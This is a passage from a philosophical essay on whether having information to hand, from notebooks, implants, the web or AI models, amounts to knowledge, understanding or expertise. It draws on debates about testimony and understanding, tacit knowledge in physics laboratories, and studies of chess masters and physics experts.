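Wheeler discusses a case from the philosopher Krist Vaesen in which someone may not deserve credit for what she knows because a tool helped her. Sissi inspects airport baggage with a new scanner that occasionally shows her a fake weapon to keep her alert. One day she spots a real gun that she would probably have missed with the old scanner. Vaesen says that she knows there is a gun in the bag but that the credit belongs to the scanner or to whoever decided to install it. Wheeler replies that if the scanner were part of her mind, the credit would be hers. If it is only an aid, he thinks Vaesen may be right about Sissi but that her case is not typical. Someone who looks up a fact on a phone uses her own abilities to find and read the answer,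 much as she would with a book, so she deserves credit for the resulting belief.

### Otis and his cards

Kenneth Aizawa, a critic of extended cognition, offers a case that looks worse for it. In Wheeler's retelling, a chemistry student named Otis misses all his organic chemistry classes. Before the exam he copies material from the textbook onto small cards, smuggles them in, and gets an A. When his tutor accuses him of cheating, he says he did go to one philosophy class, where he read Clark and Chalmers. He argues that he knew the chemistry before he sat down for the exam, because the cards were readily available, he consulted them reliably, and he trusted them without question. The tutor still objects that he didn't use the abilities that "were the whole point of the test".

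Wheeler doubts that Otis meets the conditions. Otis made the cards for one occasion, and unlike Otto's notebook, they never became an established part of how he thinks. Wheeler thinks Otis might have a good case on appeal if he had relied on such cards for a long time. His memory would then include the cards, so by writing on them and consulting them he would be using the ability that the tutor says he didn't use.

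The tutor could fail Otis whatever he knows, because cheating is unfair to the other students. Whether he knows chemistry depends largely on the questions. If they were about definitions and boiling points, the cards could have supplied every answer, and his A shows only that he had access to isolated facts. If he had to plan how to make a compound he had never come across, the cards wouldn't have been enough. Wheeler comes close to this point in a note, where he assumes that correct answers require some understanding and allows that it may have come mainly from Otis's brain.

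Ludwig (2013), in *Extended cognition in science communication*, argues that Wikipedia can be part of what someone knows about science, and that tests of public knowledge should reflect this. A survey published in 1989 caused alarm because only 34 per cent of Britons and 25 per cent of Americans seemed to be aware that the Earth takes a year to orbit the Sun. Ludwig objects that such tests exclude the sources people normally use to make sense of science. He says that if knowledge has to be in the head, nobody could know enough science.

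The kind of test Ludwig wants would usefully measure how well people can find things out. But the same survey found that only 23 per cent of Britons knew that antibiotics don't work against viruses. Someone who is sure that they do work has no reason to check Wikipedia when he catches a cold, so having access to it won't correct his mistake.

### An implant that feels like memory

Part of the resistance to Otto's case comes from the fact that he has to take out a notebook and read it. Lynch (2014), in *Neuromedia, extended knowledge and understanding*, removes this feature by imagining the functions of a smartphone shrunk to the size of cells and connected to the brain. A person with this "neuromedia" could get at everything in Wikipedia much as she now gets at her memories. For Lynch, the case raises the question of whether knowing is something we do or something we can outsource to instruments.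 (Duncan Pritchard, who imagines an even more seamless implant, thinks that education should still aim to build intellectual character.)

It is easier to believe that this person knows the facts than that Otto does, but she now knows an enormous number of them. Pedersen and Bjerring argue that the number becomes implausibly large even without an implant. They describe Lone, who spends a month copying facts from reliable websites into a searchable document on her phone. The finished document contains all the past champions of the main American sports leagues, the first 10,000 entries in the 17 times table, and the exchange rate between the dollar and the Korean won for every day of the past twenty years. She accepts each fact as she copies it, has the document with her when she needs it, and trusts it without hesitation, so she meets all four of Clark and Chalmers's conditions. If extended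 cognition and reliabilism are both true, Lone knows all of it. Pedersen and Bjerring call her condition restricted omniscience, because she knows every truth about some fairly narrow subjects.

Åsa Wikforss, whom they quote, finds it hard to accept that downloading everything there is to know about the Icelandic fishing industry would suddenly make her an expert on it. She proposes that stored information is a belief only if it responds to evidence and interacts directly with a person's other beliefs and desires. For example, a schoolgirl who thinks that all birds can fly, including ostriches, will give up the general belief when she learns that ostriches can't. If Otto had written the same general claim in his notebook, it would stay there until he thought to cross it out.

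Wikforss's condition excludes notebooks and phones. But Pedersen and Bjerring argue that a good enough implant would meet it, and they describe one that updates everything a new fact affects. If its owner learns that Jimi Hendrix was born on 27 November, not 18 September, the implant also changes his star sign from Virgo to Sagittarius. They doubt that defenders of extended cognition can avoid such cases, but they don't conclude that the view is false. Some people will give up the view because of these cases, and others will accept that future cyborgs could know a great deal.

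The worry about instant experts is weaker than it looks, because it assumes that expertise is knowing a lot of facts. If it also requires understanding, skill and judgement, Lone can know twenty years of exchange rates without being an expert on currencies. It is still odd to say that she knows the rate for some Tuesday nine years ago, but people might get used to saying it.

The implant is a bigger problem for premise 4. It meets Wikforss's condition only because, besides storing facts, it works out which of them no longer fit together. This is part of understanding, though philosophers dispute whether a device could hold part of a person's understanding. If someone with such an implant is as well off as someone who learned the same facts, the reason may be that the implant does this checking, not that she has access to the information.

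### Trusting a computer to remember

Experiments can show how people treat facts they expect to be able to look up, though they can't settle where the mind ends. In a study that Wheeler summarises, Sparrow, Liu and Wegner (2011) asked people to type forty trivia statements into a computer, such as that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain. They told half the participants that the computer would save the statements and the other half that it would delete them. They also asked half of each group to try to remember what they typed. This request made no significant difference, but people recalled more when they believed that the computer had deleted the statements. In a further experiment, the researchers gave people the names of the folders that held the statements. Participants tended to remember where a statement was when they hadn't remembered the statement itself.

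Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. These included a different experiment from the same paper, in which hard trivia questions seemed to make people think of computers, and they could not reproduce its result. Schooler and Storm (2021) did find that people remember saved information less well than deleted information if they regard the saving as reliable.

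That makes sense if people stop storing a fact themselves once they trust something else to store it. But both of Wheeler's descriptions fit the results, so we can't tell from them whether people still know the fact.

Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) found that people who had just searched the internet for explanations, such as how a zip works, rated themselves as better able to explain unrelated things that they hadn't looked up. These people also expected their brains to be more active when they answered, so they seem to have been wrong about what was in their own heads. That makes it harder for a defender of extended cognition to argue that they were right because their minds now included the internet. Their error could matter in practice, because people who think they already understand something have less reason to look it up.

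### One fact at a time

For isolated facts, premise 4 is close to the truth, and this doesn't depend on extended cognition. Suppose Otto's notebook is only an aid, so that at breakfast he doesn't know where the museum is. He will know as soon as he needs to, because he can check the notebook, and what he lacks until then hardly seems worth years of training. Physicians treat many facts this way, and look up drug doses they could have memorised. A layperson who wants to know the normal range for a thyroid hormone is about as well off as a physician who remembers it, provided he thinks to ask and gets the right answer.

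Knowing what to ask is harder when many facts have to be used together. The physician hears about tiredness, weight gain and feeling cold, and thinks of the thyroid before anyone mentions it. Because she remembers so much, facts occur to her that she wasn't looking for, and she can notice when one doesn't fit the others. The layperson gets from his handbook only what he looks up. Even if he could look up each fact as quickly as she recalls it, he would still have to know which ones to combine.

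With an AI model, he can describe all the symptoms at once and ask for a diagnosis, which helps him much more than the handbook did. But the diagnosis is one more fact he has access to. He may not understand the connections that support it, and if the patient came back a month later with a new symptom, he would have to ask again.

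## Whether understanding can be passed on by telling

A layperson who has a diagnosis but doesn't see what supports it can ask about that too. A physician or an AI model could explain to him why a failing thyroid makes people tired and cold. If a good explanation gave him the physician's understanding as easily as it gives him a fact, premise 4 would be true of much more than isolated facts. Many philosophers deny that telling can do this, and they often discuss the example of a house fire.

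Duncan Pritchard imagines that faulty wiring has burned his house down. When his young son asks why it burned down, Pritchard tells him. The boy believes his father, so he knows that faulty wiring caused the fire, and Pritchard thinks the boy therefore knows why the house burned down. But the boy has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire, so he doesn't seem to understand why the house burned down.

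### What an electrician can do

The philosopher Alison Hills treats understanding as a set of abilities that give a person "cognitive control" over an explanation. *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause* (Morita, 2024) sets out her account. If q is the reason why p, then on this account someone who understands why p believes that q is the reason and can do six things in the right circumstances. In the table, p is the fire, q is the faulty wiring, and an electrician has heard the same sentence as the boy.

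| Ability | The boy | The electrician |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow someone else's explanation of why p | Gets lost when it mentions electric current | Follows it easily |
| Explain why p in one's own words | Can only repeat that the wiring was faulty | Says that a loose connection heats up when current flows through it and can set fire to the wood beside it |
| Conclude from q that p, or that p is likely | Would not have worried if he had heard about the wiring a day earlier | Would have switched off the power |
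| Draw the matching conclusion in a similar case | Sees nothing wrong with a damaged heater cable under a rug | Sees that the rug could catch fire |
| Given p, explain it by q | Says "faulty wiring", because his father did | Says the same, and knows what evidence to look for |
| Give the right explanation in a similar case | Cannot say why a neighbour's socket is scorched | Suspects a loose connection behind it |

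The boy can say what caused this particular fire just by remembering his father's answer. If his father also told him that houses with faulty wiring can burn down, he could draw that conclusion from memory too. Memory helps him much less with the rug and the socket, because nobody has told him about them. The main difference between him and the electrician is therefore how well they can handle similar cases.

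### Three arguments for pessimism

In *Understanding and Testimony*, Hazlett (2025) uses "testimonial understanding pessimism" for the view that testimony cannot transmit understanding in the way it can transmit knowledge of facts. Pritchard, Hills and Linda Zagzebski all hold some version of it, though Zagzebski says that a good teacher can sometimes recreate the conditions that produce understanding, in the hope that the student will acquire it too. Hazlett finds an early relative of the view in the *Theaetetus*, where a jury reaches the right verdict by hearsay about something only an eyewitness could know. Socrates says that the jury lacks *epistēmē*, which many translators render as "understanding".

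Malfatti (2020), in *Can Testimony Transmit Understanding?*, identifies three arguments for pessimism and rejects them all. The most influential is that gaining understanding takes more cognitive effort than gaining knowledge from testimony. The boy can believe his father without trying, but he would have to connect the wiring with the fire for himself. (Pritchard adds that understanding is for this reason a more demanding kind of achievement than knowledge.)

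In *Can Understanding Be Transmitted by Testimony?*, Tanigawa (2025) reports Malfatti's reply that this argument seems convincing because people compare easy knowledge with hard understanding. Even believing that decoherence prevents us from observing a superposition takes a good deal of work if one first has to learn what those words mean. Hazlett points out that the hearer may also have to work out what an ambiguous speaker meant and judge whether the speaker is reliable and sincere. But some understanding is effortless. In Hazlett's example, you come home to find your pillow in tatters and your dog nibbling on a scrap of it, and you understand at once why the pillow is in that state.

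These examples show that effort can't be what distinguishes understanding from knowledge in general, but they don't explain why understanding is so often harder to acquire. In *On Understanding and Testimony*, Malfatti (2019) suggests that this is because a fact must fit in with the rest of what people believe before they understand it. They must have been able to expect it, and it must be connected to their other beliefs without contradicting them. Suppose a history teacher explains that France executed Louis XVI because a court had sentenced him to death. A student who firmly believes that the king's power was absolute will be puzzled, because he thinks an absolute monarch is the source of the law and can't be subject to it. He learned the fact by adding one belief, but to understand it he must revise some of his others, and the teacher may not know which ones.

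The argument from trust is that people acquire knowledge from others through a kind of trust that is incompatible with understanding. The idea is presumably that understanding a claim requires seeing the reasons for it oneself, and someone who takes it on trust leaves the reasons to the speaker. *Understanding by Testimony* (Gilbertson 2020) replies to Malfatti with a stronger version of one of the arguments, which escapes Malfatti's objection. Gilbertson thinks that this version also fails, and that if understanding cannot be transmitted, the nature of trust isn't the reason. He also offers the positive argument for transmission that he finds missing in Malfatti's paper, though he thinks a puzzle about transmission remains.

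Trusting someone for understanding may be different from believing what they say. *Trust and the epistemic goods*, from Cardiff University, compares this kind of trust to trying on a new pair of glasses, because the hearer takes an explanation seriously and sees what the world looks like through it. Hazlett thinks ordinary trust can be involved too. People who believe something on a speaker's word would give it up if the speaker turned out not to be credible, can refer anyone who challenges it to the speaker, and can blame the speaker if it is wrong. According to Hazlett, all of this can also be true of someone who owes their understanding to another person's explanation.

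That seems right about only some of what the electrician learns. If she found out that the father was a habitual liar, she would no longer be sure that faulty wiring had burned down this house, but she would still see how faulty wiring could burn down a house, because she never relied on his word for that.

The remaining argument is that if grasping connections between facts consists of abilities like those on Hills's list, people may not be able to pass it on in words. In *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?*, Malfatti (2019) compares this grasping to taking a penalty in football. A player can understand every instruction and trust the coach completely, but won't learn to score without kicking the ball.

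Hazlett replies, first, that the abilities result from understanding and aren't part of it. People can explain climate change and predict what a policy would do because they understand why the climate is changing. Hazlett's second reply is that some abilities don't need practice. The chef Jacques Pépin teaches people to test how well a steak is done by touching a finger to the thumb and pressing the muscle at the base of the thumb. The muscle feels like rare meat when the index finger touches the thumb, like medium rare with the middle finger, and so on to well done with the little finger. Anyone who hears this can test a steak correctly at the first attempt.

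But they can do so only because they can already feel how firm something is and compare it with something else. Pépin adds one piece of information to an ability they have had since childhood.

### Explanations for a prepared hearer

In *Testifying Understanding*, Boyd (2017) makes the main case that telling can pass on understanding, using examples of what Boyd calls easy understanding, which requires no special background or effort. A person who is told to move the paddle so that it hits the square in the early video game Pong understands how to play as soon as he takes in the sentence. Other things are easy to understand only for particular hearers. An experienced boxer who is told that fighting a left-hander is like fighting a right-hander, except that she has to counter the left hand instead of the right, may need nothing more to understand how to do it. A beginner given the same advice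 would have to think hard or practise.

In both cases, Boyd says, the hearer "slots in" new information among relations that she already grasps. Nobody can do the grasping for her, but she does it as she makes sense of the words. Nobody can believe something for another person either, and philosophers don't usually conclude from this that testimony can't transmit knowledge. So when an explanation fails to produce understanding, Boyd attributes the failure to the explanation's difficulty for that hearer, not to the nature of understanding.

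A pessimist might object that the boxer has achieved too little to count as understanding anything new. Boyd replies that she did her hard work earlier, like the golfer Tiger Woods in an example Pritchard himself uses. Woods can sink a long putt easily, but it is still an achievement because he is using a great ability and overcame the obstacles while developing it.

This is a good reply, but making it means conceding a lot to the pessimists. It shows that one sentence can give a new piece of understanding to a boxer who already understands boxing, not that she could have gained that earlier understanding from testimony alone. Boyd accepts this, and allows that a novice may get only the groundwork from testimony.

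In some cases between the novice and the expert, a speaker does nearly all the reasoning. In *Do We Deserve Credit for Everything We Understand?*, Malfatti (2021) describes Sherlock Holmes telling Dr Watson that a dead woman had come from Cardiff. Holmes explains that her coat is damp, even under the collar, which she must have turned up against the wind. Her umbrella is dry, so the wind was too strong for her to use it. The coat hasn't had time to dry, so she travelled for no more than two or three hours, and Cardiff was the only place within that distance with such weather. Watson now has all of Holmes's reasons, which he would never have found himself, and no longer depends on Holmes's word. Malfatti uses the story to show how people depend on others for knowledge, then argues that they can depend on others for understanding in the same way.

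Watson does seem to understand how Holmes inferred Cardiff from the coat, and he might be able to draw a similar inference from another damp coat. If the clue were a scratched watch, he would still need Holmes to interpret it. He has therefore gained some of the abilities Hills describes, but only for a narrow range of cases.

How well the speaker understands may matter less. Malfatti also imagines Lilith, a science teacher who studies the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and carefully explains to her students how greenhouse gases warm the planet, but privately thinks the warming is natural. Malfatti argues that Lilith's students can come to understand why temperatures are rising even though she doesn't, provided she properly understands the theory she is teaching. This is encouraging for a layperson with a handbook, since a handbook understands nothing. How much he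 learns from it depends on whether the explanation is right and on what he already knows and can do.

### Whether knowing the cause is already understanding

All this assumes that the boy knows why his house burned down without understanding it, and some philosophers doubt that too. Paulina Sliwa argues that understanding why something happened is a matter of knowing more about it and needs no special abilities. If she is right, the boy lacks only further facts, such as that current can heat a wire, and his father could tell him those as well. Pessimists would then need another reason to think that telling can't be enough.

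Hazlett argues that someone in the boy's position could naturally say that he knows faulty wiring was the cause but doesn't really know why the house burned down. He could just as naturally say that he understands why it burned down, because he knows about the wiring, but doesn't understand how the fire started. Hazlett suspects that pessimists judge understanding by ordinary intuition but judge knowledge by a theory on which knowing the cause is enough for knowing why.

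Malfatti raises a simpler doubt about the example, that a five-year-old may not know what "faulty wiring" means. If he doesn't, he hasn't understood the sentence and may not have learned even the fact. The example is fairer to pessimists if it instead uses an adult who knows what faulty wiring is but has never wondered how it could start a fire.

Such an adult can already do some of what Hills requires. Emily Sullivan and Xingming Hu, two philosophers Morita discusses, argue that knowing a cause takes the same kinds of ability as understanding does. Hu describes a child who says her toy car is moving because she pushed it, but has no idea what would have happened if she hadn't. She doesn't seem to know even that her push is the cause. So anyone who knows a cause can answer at least a few "what if" questions.

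Morita replies that people need those abilities before they can learn the cause, whereas understanding gives them new ones. Suppose Alice reads in a reliable chemistry textbook that an ammonia molecule is polar (its electric charge is unevenly spread) because it is shaped like a pyramid. To learn this, she had to judge that the book was reliable and know what "because" means. But she may have no idea what would follow if the molecule were flat, or whether a water molecule, which is bent, is polar too. If she can work these things out, she understands why ammonia is polar; otherwise she only knows the cause.

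Some of Morita's questions are harder. A student who understands why the Earth's rotation makes typhoons spin anticlockwise in the northern hemisphere should realise that the effect is pronounced only on a very large scale, and so doesn't determine which way water swirls down a bathtub drain. Many people with a reasonable idea of why typhoons spin would get this wrong. Morita admits that the standard is high, that understanding comes in degrees, and that a low degree of it is often interchangeable with knowing the cause.

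If so, the father does pass on a little understanding, at least to a hearer who knows what wiring is. Once he has told her, she can tell that the house would probably still be standing if the wiring had been sound, though she still can't say what to do about the cable under the rug.

### Understanding with a pen and paper

Hills's tests don't specify what equipment people may use when they take them. Toon's *Where is the understanding?* extends Clark and Chalmers's ideas about Otto's notebook from belief to understanding. In Toon's example, Tom asks Barbara, an aeronautical engineer, why planes experience Dutch roll, a motion in which the nose swings from side to side while the wings rock. She remembers the principles from her training but can't connect them to the motion in her head. She writes down some simplified equations, sketches a tilted plane, adds arrows to show how it will move,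 and then draws its position a moment later. By doing this, she sees that a crosswind turns the nose, which tips the plane by giving one wing more lift than the other.

Toon thinks nobody would hesitate to say that Barbara understands Dutch roll. Since she can't see the connections without pen and paper, he concludes that her understanding is partly on the page. He compares it to multiplying 567 by 843, which most people can do on paper but not in their heads.

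If Tom asked what would happen with swept-back wings, Barbara could work that out on paper too, which suggests she isn't only following a procedure she has memorised. Like Otto's notebook, the pen and paper could be either part of her mind or only an aid. Toon prefers the first view but doesn't claim to settle the question. On either view, he is right that researchers who study her understanding should look at what she does on paper.

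The harder case for Toon is Tom, who has the web address of an online aeronautics course from MIT. With enough time Tom could work through it and explain Dutch roll, but he clearly doesn't understand it now. Toon says that Tom is unlikely to have easy access to the information or to accept it automatically, and that people are reluctant to say that someone understands if he takes a long time to answer.

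These reasons don't exclude a layperson with an AI model, who can get a confident answer to almost any "what if" question within seconds and may well accept it automatically. A better reason for treating Barbara differently is that she makes the connections herself. She chooses the equations, decides where the arrows go and notices what follows, using the page to keep track of the steps. The layperson passes on a question and reads the answer. One could argue that the AI model is part of the layperson's mind, so he did make the connections, but that brings back the dispute about where a mind ends. On the ordinary view, the layperson and the AI model can together do what Hills requires, but he contributes little.

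### Effort now and effort earlier

Pessimists often say that a hearer has to work to understand what someone tells him. This could mean that he has to make an effort when he hears the explanation, or that he must already have abilities that took effort to build. The cases of the boxer and the shredded pillow are counterexamples to the first claim but not the second.

Malfatti discusses another case, from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Victor Gijsbers, which shows that making an effort when told something achieves little without the right abilities. An angel tells Isaac Newton in a dream that gravity is not a force but an effect of the way heavy bodies curve space-time. Newton is religious and believes the angel at once. Although he is one of the most capable and hard-working thinkers in history, he lacks the concepts and mathematics to use what he has heard, so he doesn't understand gravity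 any better.

An example with a smaller fire shows the difference between hearers more clearly. It is adapted from Sullivan's case, in which old nine-volt batteries in a cardboard box start a basement fire. Suppose a fire marshal tells both the homeowner and an electrician that the fire started because someone left a nine-volt battery in a box of loose coins.

The electrician knows that a nine-volt battery has both terminals close together on the same end, so she realises that a coin could have touched both and been heated by the large current flowing through it. She sees without effort that tape over the terminals would have prevented the fire, that an AA battery, with its terminals at opposite ends, would have been less likely to start one, and that the battery would have been safe in a box of wooden buttons. The homeowner has learned the same cause from the same words. He can tell that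 there would have been no fire without the battery, but he may think the cardboard was the problem and put another battery in a plastic tub with the rest of his coins.

Now the marshal adds that both terminals are on top, so a coin can connect them, and that the current then rushes through the coin and makes it hot. The homeowner pictures this and reaches for the tape. He can now also answer the questions about the AA battery and the buttons, so the marshal's explanation has given him some understanding. But if someone asks why the same kind of battery can sit in a smoke alarm for a year without getting hot, he can't answer. The electrician knows that the alarm's circuit lets only a tiny current through, which the marshal told neither of them.

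An explanation can sometimes be enough to pass on understanding, as optimists say, but only to a hearer who is ready for it, as pessimists say. They still disagree about whether this makes understanding different from knowledge, which also takes some preparation, since nobody can learn a fact from a sentence he can't follow. Tanigawa defends pessimism by distinguishing two kinds of justification. A belief is objectively justified if it is reliably linked to the truth, and subjectively justified if it makes sense by the believer's own standards. Tanigawa argues that knowledge needs the objective kind, which passes to the hearer whenever the testimony succeeds. Understanding needs the subjective kind, and whether the hearer acquires that depends on his background knowledge and abilities.

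This fits the homeowner well, since the marshal's reliability was enough to give him the fact but not the reason to use tape. But it may exaggerate the contrast between knowledge and understanding, because testimony only succeeds if the hearer has the background to follow it. Knowledge usually needs less preparation than understanding, and for practical purposes that may be the only difference.

A hearer also needs less preparation when the steps are closer together. The marshal needed only two more sentences to get the homeowner to the tape, and a few more would get him to the smoke alarm. None of the arguments for pessimism rules out a patient teacher or AI model who takes him through everything an electrician understands in steps that small, each one easy by the time he reaches it. He would then have the electrician's understanding without having found it hard, provided he still remembered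 the early steps when he needed them for the later ones.

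## What experts acquire that cannot be looked up

Even if the homeowner understood everything the electrician understands, he would probably still nick the copper when he stripped a wire, and he might not feel a loose connection when he tugged it. The electrician learned these skills through repeated practice. If most of what experts gain from training is skill of this kind, premise 2 of the argument from easy access is false, because facts and procedures aren't the main product of training.

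### Knowing how and knowing that

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something. He says a good surgeon has to know many medical truths, but being good at surgery is different from knowing them and takes practice.

Ryle argued against the idea that doing something intelligently means consulting a rule and then following it. A surgeon might consult rules badly, by thinking of the wrong one or of the right one too late. If doing anything well required consulting a rule first, she would need a second rule for consulting the first one well, a third for the second, and so on, and she would never make a cut. At some point she has to act well without consulting a rule.

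Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in *Knowing How* (2001) that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. Someone who knows where to find a scalpel knows, of some place, that she can find one there. Similarly, someone who knows how to ride a bicycle knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride. They argue that Ryle's regress doesn't threaten this view because people can act on what they know without first calling it to mind. They also distinguish knowing how from being able, since a pianist who has lost both arms may still know how to play.

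One difficulty is that someone could point to a cyclist and truthfully tell Hannah that this is a way for her to ride, and she could believe it and still fall off. Stanley and Williamson answer that people who know how to ride think of that way of riding in a practical manner, and Hannah doesn't yet. This may save their theory, but Hannah still has to practice, because the sentence gave her the fact without the practical way of thinking about it. It therefore matters little to the argument about access who is right.

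### Building a laser from the instructions

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, for instance, but couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. Polanyi called such knowledge tacit.

In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied how physicists learned to build a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser. He recalls in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that the journals contained very good information about how to build one, but everyone who worked only from the articles ended up with something that looked like a laser and didn't work. Nobody succeeded without spending time in a laboratory that already had a working one.

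The trouble was the length of a wire. The laser needs a sudden burst of current from a capacitor, a large device that stores charge, and a long wire resists sudden changes in current. People who had visited a working laboratory built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the top electrode. Those who had only a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long. A circuit diagram shows which parts to connect, but not how far apart they should be.

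"Keep the wire short" is easy to write down, so this story doesn't show that some knowledge can't be put into words. Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, includes such cases by defining tacit knowledge as what scientists can pass on by personal contact but cannot, or did not, put into words or diagrams. They may keep a trick to themselves, not realise that a newcomer needs to hear about it, or not know that something they do matters. Other things are easier to show than to describe. The hardest of Collins's cases to put into words is speaking one's native language in well-formed phrases, which people do without knowing how.

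His study of sapphire comes closer to something that words can't convey. For about twenty years, physicists in Moscow reported that sapphire crystals, once set vibrating, kept going for far longer than anyone in the West could make them. A team from Glasgow visited Moscow, a Moscow physicist twice came to work in Glasgow, and in June 1999 they finally matched the Russian results. Some of what the Glasgow team learned would fit in a sentence, such as hanging the crystal from a shorter thread. But their leader thought that the main thing they had learned was patience. They used to accept a figure if they got it several times in a morning, whereas their visitor would go on making tiny changes for days before he believed it. "Be patient" is easy to write down too, but it doesn't tell a physicist when another adjustment is worth trying and when the crystal is no good. (One of the crystals he left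 in Glasgow did turn out to be worse than he had said.)

### What a chess master sees

A defender of easy access could reply that tacit knowledge shrinks as people put it into words, so a good enough handbook would eventually contain most of it. Research on chess suggests a different problem with handbooks.

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters are much better than weaker players at thinking of the right moves, though they don't consider more of them. Masters can also look at a position from a real game for a few seconds and rebuild it almost perfectly from memory. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, gave this task to a master, a strong amateur and a beginner, who each looked for five seconds at positions with 24 to 26 pieces. On average the master put about 16 pieces on the right squares, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were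 shuffled at random, the master did no better than the others, and all three did worse than the beginner had with real positions. The master's advantage therefore didn't come from a better general memory.

Three players is a small sample, and the master was out of practice, but *Expert Chess Memory* (Gobet and Simon, 1998) reports a similar pattern among 26 players. Masters placed 92 per cent of the pieces correctly in real positions, the next level of player 57 per cent and strong amateurs 32 per cent. With random positions, the figures were 19, 14 and 12 per cent. The small advantage of stronger players with random positions seems to be real. *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) pools 28 samples from chess, music, programming and other fields, and reports a correlation of 0.41 between expertise and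 memory for random material, or 0.29 after a correction for missing studies with weak results.

Chase and Simon's explanation is that masters remember a position in chunks, groups of pieces they recognise as a unit. The table divides a typical middle-game position with 24 pieces. Letters stand for columns, from a to h starting at White's left, and numbers for rows, counting from White's side.

| What a master recognises | Pieces | Number |
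| --- | --- | --- |
| Black's king in a familiar shelter | King g8, bishop g7, knight f6, pawns d6, e7, f7, g6, h7 | 8 |
| White's king on the other side of the board | King b1, pawns a2, b2, c2 | 4 |
| White's attack on Black's king | Queen d2, bishop e3, rook h1, pawns g4, h4 | 5 |
| A white pawn in the centre and its defenders | Pawn e4, pawn f3, knight c3 | 3 |
| Black's attack on the knight at c3, beside two unmoved pawns | Queen a5, rook c8, pawns a7, b7 | 4 |

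A beginner has to remember 24 pieces on 24 squares, but people can hold only about seven items in short-term memory. The master has seen the shelter around Black's king many times before and recognises it at a glance. Because the pattern is already in his long-term memory, he only has to keep a label for it in mind instead of its eight pieces. Four more labels cover the rest of the board. To rebuild the position, he takes one label, quickly puts down its pieces, pauses, and goes on to the next. If someone shuffles the pieces, these patterns mostly disappear and he has almost as much to remember as the beginner. A few small patterns still turn up by chance, which would explain why masters keep a slight advantage.

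The pauses are the main evidence for this account. Chase and Simon counted a gap of more than two seconds as the boundary between two chunks. In one position, the master placed 23 pieces in bursts of eight, four, five, three and three. Pieces placed within a chunk were much more likely than chance to defend each other, stand side by side or be of the same kind and colour. Pieces separated by a long pause were related about as often as random pairs.

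Most of the master's chunks were smaller than that. His first chunk in a middle-game position averaged 3.8 pieces, compared with 2.4 for the beginner. He also recalled more chunks than the others, although the theory had predicted that everyone would recall about the same number. Gobet and Simon found that the masters they studied used substantially larger chunks, and they revised the theory to include templates, large patterns with slots for details that vary from game to game.

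Recognising a pattern also brings moves to mind. In the position above, White's queen and bishop are lined up so that the bishop can go to h6 and force a trade with the bishop guarding Black's king. Black can give up a rook for the knight on c3 to break up the pawns in front of White's king. A master would think of both moves immediately, while a beginner would have to find them among dozens of legal moves.

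Researchers often estimate that a master knows about 50,000 chunks. Someone could print them all in a book, so in a sense they are information. But to find the right page, a beginner would have to recognise the pattern on the board, which is what he wanted the book for. Masters may not be much help either, since Gobet and Simon report that they almost never mention chunks when describing a position, perhaps because they find them too obvious or have no words for them.

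### Sorting physics problems

Chess might be unusual because it depends so much on what the board looks like. Physics problems come in words, but training changes what people notice in them too. In Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, eight advanced doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a mechanics course each sorted 24 textbook problems, without solving them, into groups that they would solve in similar ways.

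The undergraduates and doctoral students each sorted the problems into between eight and nine piles on average. The undergraduates mostly grouped problems by the objects in them, such as "rotational things" or blocks on slopes. The doctoral students mostly grouped them by the law they would use to solve them, such as the conservation of energy. On the first sort, the doctoral students took 45 seconds per problem, compared with the undergraduates' 30, because they had to work out the law, while a slope is usually mentioned in the problem.

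Another of these experiments shows how this difference affects a solution. The problem was to find the maximum compression of a spring when a block falls onto it from a height. A physicist suspected an energy problem as soon as she read that the block "is dropped from a height", then equated the block's energy at the top with the energy in the compressed spring. A student remembered formulas for the force of gravity and the force of a spring, and set the two forces equal.

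Both of the student's formulas are true, but setting the forces equal gives the point where the block could rest on the spring, and a falling block goes well past that point. For a one-kilogram block that falls one metre onto a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, his method gives a compression of about one centimetre, but the right answer is about fifteen. He had got an A in a mechanics course, so he had surely met the conservation of energy, but he didn't see that it applied here.

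The physicists seemed to be reading the same words as the novices. When Chi and colleagues asked other students and graduate students to circle the words that helped them judge a problem's difficulty, the more advanced group circled fewer words, and the novices had circled almost all of these too. The physicists added descriptions that the problems didn't contain, such as "before and after situation".

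The contrast between experts and novices is probably less sharp than textbooks suggest. Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer report in *Differentiating expert and novice cognitive structures* that attempts to repeat the sorting study often fail because the result depends heavily on which problems the researchers choose. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre found in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices* that misleading surface similarities made experts do worse too. But the spring example doesn't depend on how people sort cards. It shows that someone can remember the right sentence and still fail to use it.

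This is the best argument against premise 2. Training gives people facts, but it also teaches them to see what matters and organises the facts so that the right ones come to mind. A store of sentences can contain every fact a physicist knows but lack this organisation, so a person with access to the store has only part of the physicist's expertise, and perhaps not the larger part.

Researchers disagree about how much conscious reasoning experts do. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart held that beginners follow rules, while experts in familiar situations simply see what to do. Gobet objects that this leaves out the analysis that even chess grandmasters do. *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* (Rousse and Scapini, 2026) defends the Dreyfus view and gives the example of an experienced nurse who notices from a patient's breathing or colour that he is getting worse, often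 before the monitors register it. On either view, she has learned something that isn't on her checklist.

### Fields where training adds little

Trained intuition is worth having only if it is accurate, and in some fields experts have trained for years and acquired confident intuitions that are not very accurate.

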